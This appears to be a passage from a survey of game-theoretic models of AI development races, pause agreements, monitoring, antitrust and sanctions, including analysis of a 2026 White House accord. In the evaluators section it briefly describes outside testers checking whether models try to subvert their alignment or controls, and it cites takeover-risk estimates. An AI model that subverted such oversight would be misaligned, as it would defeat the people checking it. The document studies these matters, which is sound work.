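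Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, which they justify by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, and they leave restarting to future work. The assumption fits a company that closes its research division better than one that postpones a training run. Real pauses probably lie somewhere between their model and the repeated game.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay averaging 1/ω. A firm that stops first then falls further behind while its rival continues, and it remains exposed to a disaster. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

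In the main numerical example, a disaster would strike after 1 unit of time on average, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average lag before a firm notices that its rival has stopped exceeds 15 units. A firm would therefore stop alone even if its rival had only a 6 per cent chance of noticing before disaster strikes. It would accept these odds because safe profits forever are worth more than eight times as much as continuing to race. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 7 units.

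Faster news rules out the endless race but leaves a war of attrition, in which each firm wants the race to end but hopes the other will stop first. The firm that stops second ends up with the better technology. For short lags in this example, that advantage is worth about as much as the firms lose by racing together for one average lag, so holding out much longer than that isn't worthwhile. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit is of order 1/ω, so halving the lag roughly halves the overshoot.

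### Why faster detection can backfire

Slow news is less damaging than distrust. Fudenberg and Koh go on to assume that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever happens. With an average lag of 2 units in the same example, their formulas give three zones of trust:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% (low trust) | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
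| 9% to 17% (medium trust) | Willing firms may all stop at once, or nobody may ever stop |
| Above 17% (high trust) | An endless race between two willing firms is no longer certain, and becomes less likely as trust rises |

At 50 per cent trust, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 per cent. So little trust is enough because continued racing is almost suicidal in this example. With a hazard rate of 0.6, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless trust is above 38 per cent.

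Faster detection makes it harder for firms to stop together on an agreed date, but it helps a firm that stops alone and hopes its rival will follow. With an agreed date, each firm has to trust the other to stop, and is tempted to keep going until it learns that the other has done so. Faster detection adds to this temptation by reducing what a firm loses by waiting for the news. When one firm stops first, faster detection shortens the time in which it is exposed.

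When trust is about 8 per cent, firms can stop together on an agreed date if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 units. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, firms are too tempted to wait for confirmation and going first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, a firm is willing to go first, and stopping becomes possible again. Unlike an increase in trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, although only within a narrow range of low trust.

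### How many firms will sign

The AI industry has more than two serious developers, and a larger group is harder to hold together. Economists who study cartels have a test for whether such a group will last. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark called a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A member may gain by leaving because outsiders enjoy the cartel's high price without restricting their own sales. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett applied the test to environmental treaties, which let outsiders benefit from pollution cuts that members pay for. He found that a treaty could keep many members only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation at all.

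Firms have the same incentive to free-ride on each other's precaution against a shared hazard. Extending the two-firm example to five firms shows how strong that incentive is. Each firm wins with probability one fifth if all five take equal precaution, a firm's lead is measured against the average of the other four, and every disaster still costs each firm 300. Members of the agreement choose the precaution that maximizes their combined payoff, while outsiders keep theirs at 0.10.

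| Firms that sign | Members' precaution | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −115.5 |
| Three | 0.80 | −91 | −42 |
| All five | 1.00 | −30 | – |

Every firm prefers the full agreement to a race, but a firm would earn more by leaving, 10.5, if the other four kept to the agreement. A group of four would also lose a member. In this example, the largest stable agreement has three members, however many firms are racing, and even the third member is indifferent between staying and leaving. An agreement among three of the five firms is still worth having because it reduces the expected number of disasters per period from 0.45 to 0.24, although the two firms outside it get most of the benefit.

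The test assumes that after a departure the remaining members do whatever is best for them. If they could commit to a grim trigger, with all five returning to 0.10 after any breach, the full agreement would hold whenever δ^T is at least 0.32. Carrying out the threat would lower each loyal firm's payoff by 54 per period, so a firm thinking of leaving may not believe it. The windfall clause relies on a similar threat, since a single refusal cancels it.

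A firm outside the agreement does more damage if the danger comes only from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If four firms stop and a fifth at the same level continues, the hazard is as high as before. A developer well behind the leaders adds no danger until it reaches the level where they stopped, so they have some time to persuade it to stop too.

### Sharing technology to keep a rival out

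A leader can persuade a laggard to stop doing research by sharing technology with it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states whose research produces ordinary AI advances, sometimes causes accidents that harm both, and may eventually produce a "transformative" AI. The winner of the race to build it gains a lasting benefit, and the loser suffers lasting harm. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

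Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the agreement.

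Cooperation sometimes requires a gap between leader and laggard that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, both states cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to share. A larger penalty for losing can also help sustain cooperation. When Stafford and Trager reduce this penalty from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

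The bargain can also hold when the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, because the laggard may value free technology more than a small chance of winning. This works best when transformative AI is many periods away, or when accidents are likely or severe.

The title of Stafford and Trager's paper refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although those that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. A similar bargain between AI companies would require the leader to give away trade secrets but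 leave it free to continue, and might run into antitrust law. The model doesn't include spending on safety, so it can be used to show that there would be fewer racers, but not that the remaining one would be careful.

### Outside evaluators as monitors

Until 2026, outsiders had little chance of noticing a breach inside an AI company. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Such tests miss what a company does with a model internally, often long before release. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

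Outside evaluators gained better access in the autumn, after leading companies promised in September to admit them, partly through the White House accord. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Sizov's *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026), an article in Ukrainian. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

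OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised in September.

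These evaluators assess the risks at one company, usually focusing on whether its models are misaligned, and none of them checks whether rivals are complying with an agreement to slow down. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. A breach on the first day of that assessment would have become public about three months later. In the repeated two-firm example, that lag would be short enough to sustain the agreement unless firms thought the race more likely than not to end within three months. A breach that began after the evaluators had left would take much longer to become public.

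Secrecy is a harder problem than speed. Rivals who had agreed to slow down would want to know how much computing power each company uses, how it trains its models and how quickly its research is advancing. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it can't share publicly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it was trying to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable in a race, but competitors would have to accept METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

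Rival firms might accept an evaluator's findings if they trusted the evaluator, since an agreement needs only a reliable answer to whether each firm has complied. An evaluator working inside a company may also learn whether its managers seriously intend to stop when their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that would raise trust as well as speed up detection, and so avoid the range in which faster detection backfires. But this kind of evidence is hard to keep convincing once it is redacted. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to read it. A rival deciding whether to stop first would have even less information than they did.

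## The White House accord of September 2026 in a calibrated race model

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies that autumn are one part of this commitment. Two months after the signing, Gan applied his race model to the accord. He had calibrated the model by setting its parameters to reproduce chosen figures for the speed and danger of AI development. He concluded that the accord might make development somewhat safer but would not slow it down.

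### What the signatories promised

The accord lists four layers of controls and audits for each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

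The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" these layers, which is weaker than the requirement described in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national-security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, criticizes this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He argues that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The agreements he worked on had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable by law. He finds the word "will" only near the end of the accord, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety.

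The companies also describe themselves as "committed to doing this", so a company that ignored the four layers would at least be embarrassed. But the accord contains no penalties, doesn't require the companies to publish audit results, and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. It leaves legislation for later, when "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

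Martin also complains that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. He argues that they will slow down only if safety failures cost them more than falling behind does. Gan's model quantifies that comparison.

### Computing power, danger and the prize

In Gan's model, three firms each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 per cent. Each firm chooses a share for capability research and keeps to it throughout a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

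Research accelerates during the takeoff period because better models help with the work and each firm's computing power doubles every six months. This acceleration limits the time a firm loses by doing less research. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22, partly because the slower firm has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

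The danger at any moment is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of having models of the current capability in use, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k change as capability rises. A year of safety research at the usual 5 per cent cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been.

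Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage, but it also makes each stage last longer. In Gan's calibration, the extra safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure to danger. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even firms that coordinated perfectly would not slow down.

A disaster at any firm wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, each firm keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth 3B. Arriving a month earlier multiplies a firm's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A firm a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time.

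### The racing hurdle

To compare racing with coordination, Gan asks how much a month's delay must improve safety before firms will accept it. He measures the improvement with the "value of a month", V, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard when all the firms take one month longer. Cumulative hazard, H, is the danger added up over the takeoff period, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). If V is 1 per cent, a month's delay raises everyone's chance of survival by about 1 per cent of its current level.

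Suppose first that a common rule sets one research share for all the firms, chosen to maximize their combined payoff. Because one of them still wins the prize, a month's delay costs them only the discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. The firms should therefore keep slowing down until V falls to r.

A racing firm that considers a month's delay on its own faces a different calculation:

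- It creates a third of the hazard, so its delay improves everyone's chance of survival by only V/3.
- It loses 0.25 per cent of its payoff to discounting.
- Its chance of the prize falls by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3B, that is a loss of 0.05B. A firm that survives can expect 2B in total, so the loss is 2.5 per cent of its payoff.

The delay costs it 2.75 per cent altogether, so V/3 must be at least 2.75 per cent and V at least three times that. With N firms, and with π as the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half here), the condition is

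V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. In his calibration it is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.50 points come from the hazard externality, Gan's term for the hazard that each firm creates for its two rivals and ignores, which corresponds to the rival's ignored loss in the two-firm example. The contest effect accounts for the remaining 7.5 points.

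The table shows the effect of removing one or both of these forces. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share he reports.

| Situation | Hurdle, per cent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each firm counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
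| Racing, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The accord does not change the racing hurdle, because each firm can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from being early. Its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, although in Gan's model firms respond to greater safety effort partly by racing faster.

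### Where the numbers come from

The 75 per cent risk and the 50 per cent research share are assumptions. Gan took the risk, along with the 18 months and the number of firms, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the value of κ that makes racing firms devote half their computing power to research. So the contest part of the hurdle is 8.3 minus the 0.75 that the other two forces account for.

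Gan's figure therefore measures how strong the contest for customers would have to be to make the assumed behaviour rational. It isn't evidence that this contest drives real AI companies. If executives were hurrying because they feared China or thought the danger was exaggerated, this method would still attribute their haste to the contest.

The contest's share of the risk also depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the risk under the common rule. If he first makes each firm count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The shares differ because the two forces magnify each other. A firm that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed, including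 a better chance of the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap.

Gan also refits the model to a 25 per cent risk, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100:

| | At 75 per cent risk | At 25 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, per cent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the gap that the contest explains if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
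| The same, if he removes the hazard externality first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, a common rule still prevents most disasters, but the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, Gan can't fit the model to a 50 per cent research share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push firms above that share. In surveys he cites, AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure the model needs. Still, an executive who put the risk from a fast takeoff at 10 per cent would have enough reason to race even without a contest for the prize.

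If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 per cent share an equilibrium. Published median forecasts of its length run from 9 to 18 months. If κ is kept at 0.075, the race is even faster, and when the period is 9 or 12 months long, firms devote 95 per cent of their computing power to research, the most they can.

The number of firms also has a large effect. With κ unchanged, two racing firms would put only 11 per cent of their computing power into research and run a 53 per cent risk. Four or five firms would again reach the 95 per cent limit, with a risk of 81 per cent. Five of the accord's six signatories develop advanced models, so the three-firm case may understate the pressure to race.

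The common rule would nearly halt research. A share of 0.06 per cent still produces an AI better than human scientists within 69 months, but only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. By the end, each firm would have nearly 2,900 times as much as it started with. Gan treats this growth as given, but it is hard to see who would pay for it while the models were barely improving. A rule that delayed arrival by no more than a year seems easier to imagine, but in Gan's model it lowers the risk only to 47 per cent.

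The common rule also may not be the best policy for society, because it maximizes only joint profit. Harm to outsiders is a reason to go even more slowly, while customers' benefits from better AI are a reason to go faster.

Gan's hurdles indicate how large those benefits would have to be. The racing pace would be right for society only if a month's delay lost 8.3 per cent of everything at stake, or more than 60 per cent a year. Almost nobody could think delay that harmful. At 25 per cent risk, the figure is 1.7 per cent a month, or nearly a fifth a year. That is still a very large loss, but someone who expected AI to cure major diseases soon might defend the estimate.

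### When one firm slows down alone

If one firm adopts the common rule's 0.06 per cent while the others remain free, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent. Gan finds that the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the improvement comes from the first firm's own restraint, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if its rivals had not slowed.

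The 27 per cent figure slightly understates the effect of restraint by one firm. When danger is very high, a large cut in hazard produces only a modest fall in the probability of disaster, because the remaining hazard would often be enough to cause one. Measured by cumulative hazard, the restrained firm achieves about 42 per cent of the common rule's reduction. In the two-firm example, where the rival doesn't respond, one firm that moves to 0.60 achieves half the reduction that both would achieve together.

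Gan's formulas also show who gains. The payoffs below are multiples of B, the value of a surviving firm without the prize.

| Situation | Risk of disaster | Payoff of the firm acting alone | Payoff of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | – | 0.48 |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 57% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| All three follow the common rule | 6% | – | 1.6 |
| One breaks the common rule by raising its share to 5% | 19% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

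A firm that slows alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff and roughly doubles that of each rival. All three firms would be much better off under the common rule, but each would do better still if only the other two obeyed it. A firm gains most from a fairly small breach. Raising its research share from 0.06 to 5 per cent would earn it 2.7, compared with 2.2 if it returned to 50 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to notice when a company used a few per cent of its computing power for the wrong purpose.

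Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But the firms in his model choose their research shares only once, so they can't punish a breach as they could in a repeated game.

Anthropic gave up a unilateral commitment of this kind in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, had required it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

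Gan's results support part of this reasoning. Restraint costs a firm much more and achieves much less if the firm acts alone. The real cost could be higher than in the model, where a restrained firm keeps a business worth B even though it finishes about four years after its rivals. Anthropic reportedly had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and a company in that position might not survive that long.

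But one firm's restraint does not make the world less safe in any of the cases that Gan reports. Even a partial slowdown, in which a firm cut its research share to 10 per cent, would lower the risk to 68 per cent. By Gan's formulas, the firm would give up only one or two per cent of its expected payoff, because everyone's better odds of survival would almost offset its worse odds of winning.

Anthropic's conclusion depends on some firms being more careful than others. Gan's three firms are identical, so it doesn't matter which of them is ahead. If the firm that pauses does the best safety research, and can do it only with the most advanced models, its absence could make the others' progress more dangerous. This is plausible, but any company can say it about itself, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

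Rivals might also speed up when one firm slows. Gan shows that, for a small slowdown, rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B and speed up if it is worth less. With three firms the threshold is 3B, exactly the prize he assumes, so the baseline gives no reason to expect either response. If the prize were smaller, rivals would speed up, making a small slowdown slightly less effective.

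### Publishing every finding

Two things slow the race to the coordinated pace in Gan's model. One is a binding rule, and the other is for every firm to publish all its capability findings immediately, which he calls open source in its ideal form. When every firm does this, they all work from the same frontier and arrive together.

Publication removes the contest effect because no firm can get ahead. It also removes the hazard externality. When one of three firms does more research, it adds only a third as much to the total hazard as the same increase by all three. With separate frontiers, the firm still brings its own arrival forward in full, but with a shared frontier it brings arrival forward by only a third as much. It therefore weighs hazard against time in the same proportion as the industry does, and stops at V = r. Removing the contest alone would leave each firm with a research share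 of 0.33 per cent, whereas complete publication lowers the average to 0.06 per cent.

This goes much further than the bargain studied by Stafford and Trager, in which a leader shares only its older discoveries. It also differs from telling rivals how capable one's models are, which in the 2016 model can make a close race more dangerous. Rivals here receive the findings themselves, so they have no lead to close.

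Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal. They usually arrive late, which gives the publisher a head start. Firms also keep some research private, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals who may publish nothing in return. The accord doesn't require firms to share research, since a firm can let an evaluator inspect its safety controls without giving competitors anything useful.

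Two further simplifications favour publication. Gan models disaster as a loss of control over misaligned AI, so he doesn't count the danger that criminals or terrorists might use published findings. He also leaves out the expense of research and counts only its effect on timing and danger. If research were expensive and rivals could use the results for free, each firm would want the others to pay for it, and progress might fall below even the coordinated pace.

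### Antitrust law and agreements about speed

The common rule maximizes the firms' joint profit, which is also a cartel's aim. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, and a court may see an agreement to develop products more slowly as much the same. Dario Amodei therefore asked the US government in September 2026 to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI companies could work together on safety.

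On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The allegation doesn't establish that they broke the law, but companies that can be sued over public statements have reason to be careful about signing anything more definite.

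Eleven days later, the accord's signatories promised to meet regularly. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Martin's Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal antitrust enforcers would not act, though he considers this unclear. Such a signal would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing.

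Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements to limit speed. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Department of Justice assesses qualifying joint ventures and work on standards by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. Rivals could probably make a good case for agreeing on how to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. They would find it harder to justify an agreement that each will cut its research to a fraction of 1 per cent of its computing power.

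Even so, a limit on research differs somewhat from a limit on output. Under Gan's common rule, firms shift computing power from research to customers, who get more service from current models but wait longer for better ones. Gan thinks his model supports treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. But the model leaves out prices and customer demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain, and he doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss how fast to release their models could easily start discussing prices too.

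A limit set by law would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. It would also bind a firm that preferred to stay out. The legislation that the accord contemplates would make the four layers of controls and audits compulsory, but it would not limit how fast each company develops AI.

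## Peer and state sanctions in evolutionary race models

The White House accord has no penalties. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and their co-authors have spent several years modelling what penalties would do in an AI race and who should impose them. They use evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how traits spread through a population. Each firm in these models follows a fixed strategy, compares its results with those of other firms, and tends to copy whatever does well, rather than working out its best choice. The models show which strategy spreads.

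A firm compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen firm and copies that firm's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the other firm's payoff minus its own and β measures how strongly firms respond to success. If the other firm earns 20 more, the chance of copying is 55 per cent when β is 0.01 and 88 per cent when β is 0.1. Firms also occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

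### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets up the basic race, in which pairs of firms compete to complete W steps of development. A safe firm pays a cost c in every round and advances one step. An unsafe firm pays nothing and advances s steps, but with probability p it has a setback and loses its gains. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the firms split if they finish together. The firms also share an income b each round, in proportion to their speed.

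In the standard case W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. Two safe firms then earn an average of 51 each per round. When a safe firm meets an unsafe one, the unsafe firm always finishes first and the safe firm earns 0.6. The payoff formulas give these averages:

| Setback risk p | Each of two safe firms | Each of two unsafe firms | A safe firm in an evenly mixed population | An unsafe firm in an evenly mixed population |
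|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 26 | 92 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 26 | 46 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 26 | 11 |

The strategy that earns more in an evenly mixed population tends to take over. Safe play therefore spreads if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent in this case. The firms collectively earn more from safe play if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent. The range between 33 and 78 per cent is a dilemma region, where unsafe play spreads although every firm would earn more if all were safe. Below 33 per cent, unsafe play spreads and makes the firms better off. Han and colleagues regard risk-taking in this range as socially desirable and describe rules that suppress it as over-regulation.

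That last judgement depends on two assumptions. The first is that "social welfare" means the average payoff of the racing firms, so it corresponds to the joint-profit benchmark. Han and colleagues find the same regions in short races when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the model doesn't count harm to people outside the race. The second is that payoffs are measured per round, so a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time is worth 50 per cent more. This measure suits a firm that enters one race after another. If there were only one race and the firms added up their earnings from it, they would jointly prefer safety at any setback risk above 1 per cent.

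Imitating a rival's last move can sustain cooperation in many repeated games, but it does not help in a short race. By the time a safe firm responds, its unsafe rival is already ahead and goes on to win. More competitors make the problem worse, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe firm that wins.

In a very long race the prize matters less than the income from each round. If the race takes a million steps and an unsafe firm has a 50 per cent chance each round of being exposed and losing that round's income, safe play spreads at every level of risk. When the risk is below 33 per cent, however, the firms would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy might have to encourage risk-taking in such a race, for instance by monitoring less.

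### Punishment and reward between firms

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds a punisher that always develops safely to the short race. After its rival has acted unsafely, the punisher slows the rival down, but also slows itself down somewhat. A real company might do this by reporting a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with the rival.

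If the sanction slows both firms by 0.5, punishers spread at the expense of unsafe firms once the setback risk is above 72 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for ordinary safe firms. If it slows both by 1, the threshold falls to about 60 per cent. This sanction stops the punisher, because a safe firm's speed is only 1. The unsafe firm still wins, but it needs about three times as many rounds, which makes unsafe play less rewarding. A sanction of 1.5 stops both firms and lowers the threshold to 33 per cent, so punishers spread throughout the dilemma region. Punishment can therefore raise safety even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, whereas in most games of cooperation it works only if it does the punisher little harm.

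When every firm is safe, punishers earn the same as safe firms that never punish, so the number of punishers may fall by chance. Unsafe firms can then spread again until punishers recover.

Over-regulation occurs when a sanction slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little. If a sanction reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the offender's by 1, the punisher then moves at 0.7 and the unsafe firm at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. By the model's formulas, punishers would take over even at a setback risk of 20 per cent, where firms earn 51 each by being safe and could have earned 62 by being unsafe. Han and colleagues allow only safe firms to use the sanction, and only against unsafe ones. They acknowledge that real firms may have worse reasons to slow a competitor, and all of them would want a way to do so that barely slowed themselves.

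A rewarder, by contrast, slows itself to speed up a safe rival, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. This improves on ordinary safe play only if the recipient gains more speed than the rewarder loses. In one example the rewarder gives up 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, so two rewarders each advance at 2.5, faster than an unsafe firm. They can then displace unsafe firms at any setback risk above 44 per cent. The example assumes that collaboration saves more time than skipping safety precautions does, which is a lot to expect of direct competitors.

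Rewarders rarely last, because a safe firm that accepts help without returning it does better. They are still useful because they displace unsafe firms before ordinary safe firms replace them. In the low-risk region, unsafe firms then replace those safe firms, so rewards don't cause over-regulation. In the dilemma region, punishment is usually at least as effective as rewards. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards where the danger of a technology is unknown, and strong sanctions where it is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products. Their advice for the unknown case would be harder to defend if outsiders suffered most of the harm.

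### Sanctions only for broken pledges

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe work only in the dilemma region, but it would have to know the setback risk and the speed gain in advance. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before each race, the two firms may pledge to develop safely. The pledge binds them only if both make it. Only a firm that breaks a binding pledge is punished, so a firm that refuses to pledge can take risks without sanction.

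Firms in the model follow one of five strategies. Two involve signing a safety pledge and keeping it, with or without punishing signers who cheat. The other three are to sign and cheat, to refuse and develop unsafely, and to refuse but develop safely anyway. When the risk of a setback is low, firms that refuse and develop unsafely take over. At intermediate risk, signers that keep the pledge and punish cheats take over, and at high risk most firms develop safely without a pledge. These outcomes are close to what the firms would choose together at each level of risk.

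The result follows because a signer also develops unsafely if its rival refuses to sign, so the refuser can't exploit it. If both sign, both develop safely and each firm gets 51. If one refuses, both develop unsafely and each gets 77 × (1 − p). Leaving aside the small cost of making a pledge, signing is the better choice when p is above about 33 per cent, the same point at which safety becomes better for the firms jointly. The sanction is needed only against firms that sign and then cut corners. Some firms do this when the sanction is weak, which is a concern for any accord without penalties.

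An institution outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, can impose the sanction instead of a rival, with similar results. Punishing all unsafe work suppresses risk-taking when the risk of a setback is low. Halving the penalty reduces this problem but leaves more unsafe play in the dilemma region. Punishing only broken pledges largely avoids this trade-off.

In the two-firm example, a firm that has promised a precaution of 0.60 gains 12.5 by dropping to 0.10, so an expected penalty just above 12.5 deters a breach. If the authority catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 25. Both firms would sign such a pledge, but they would not voluntarily commit to the social optimum of 0.90. To reach 0.90, the state would have to punish every firm that fell short, whether or not it had signed, with an expected penalty above 32. Over-regulation is a minor danger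 because speed has no social value in this example. Forcing both firms to a precaution of 1 would reduce social welfare by only 1.

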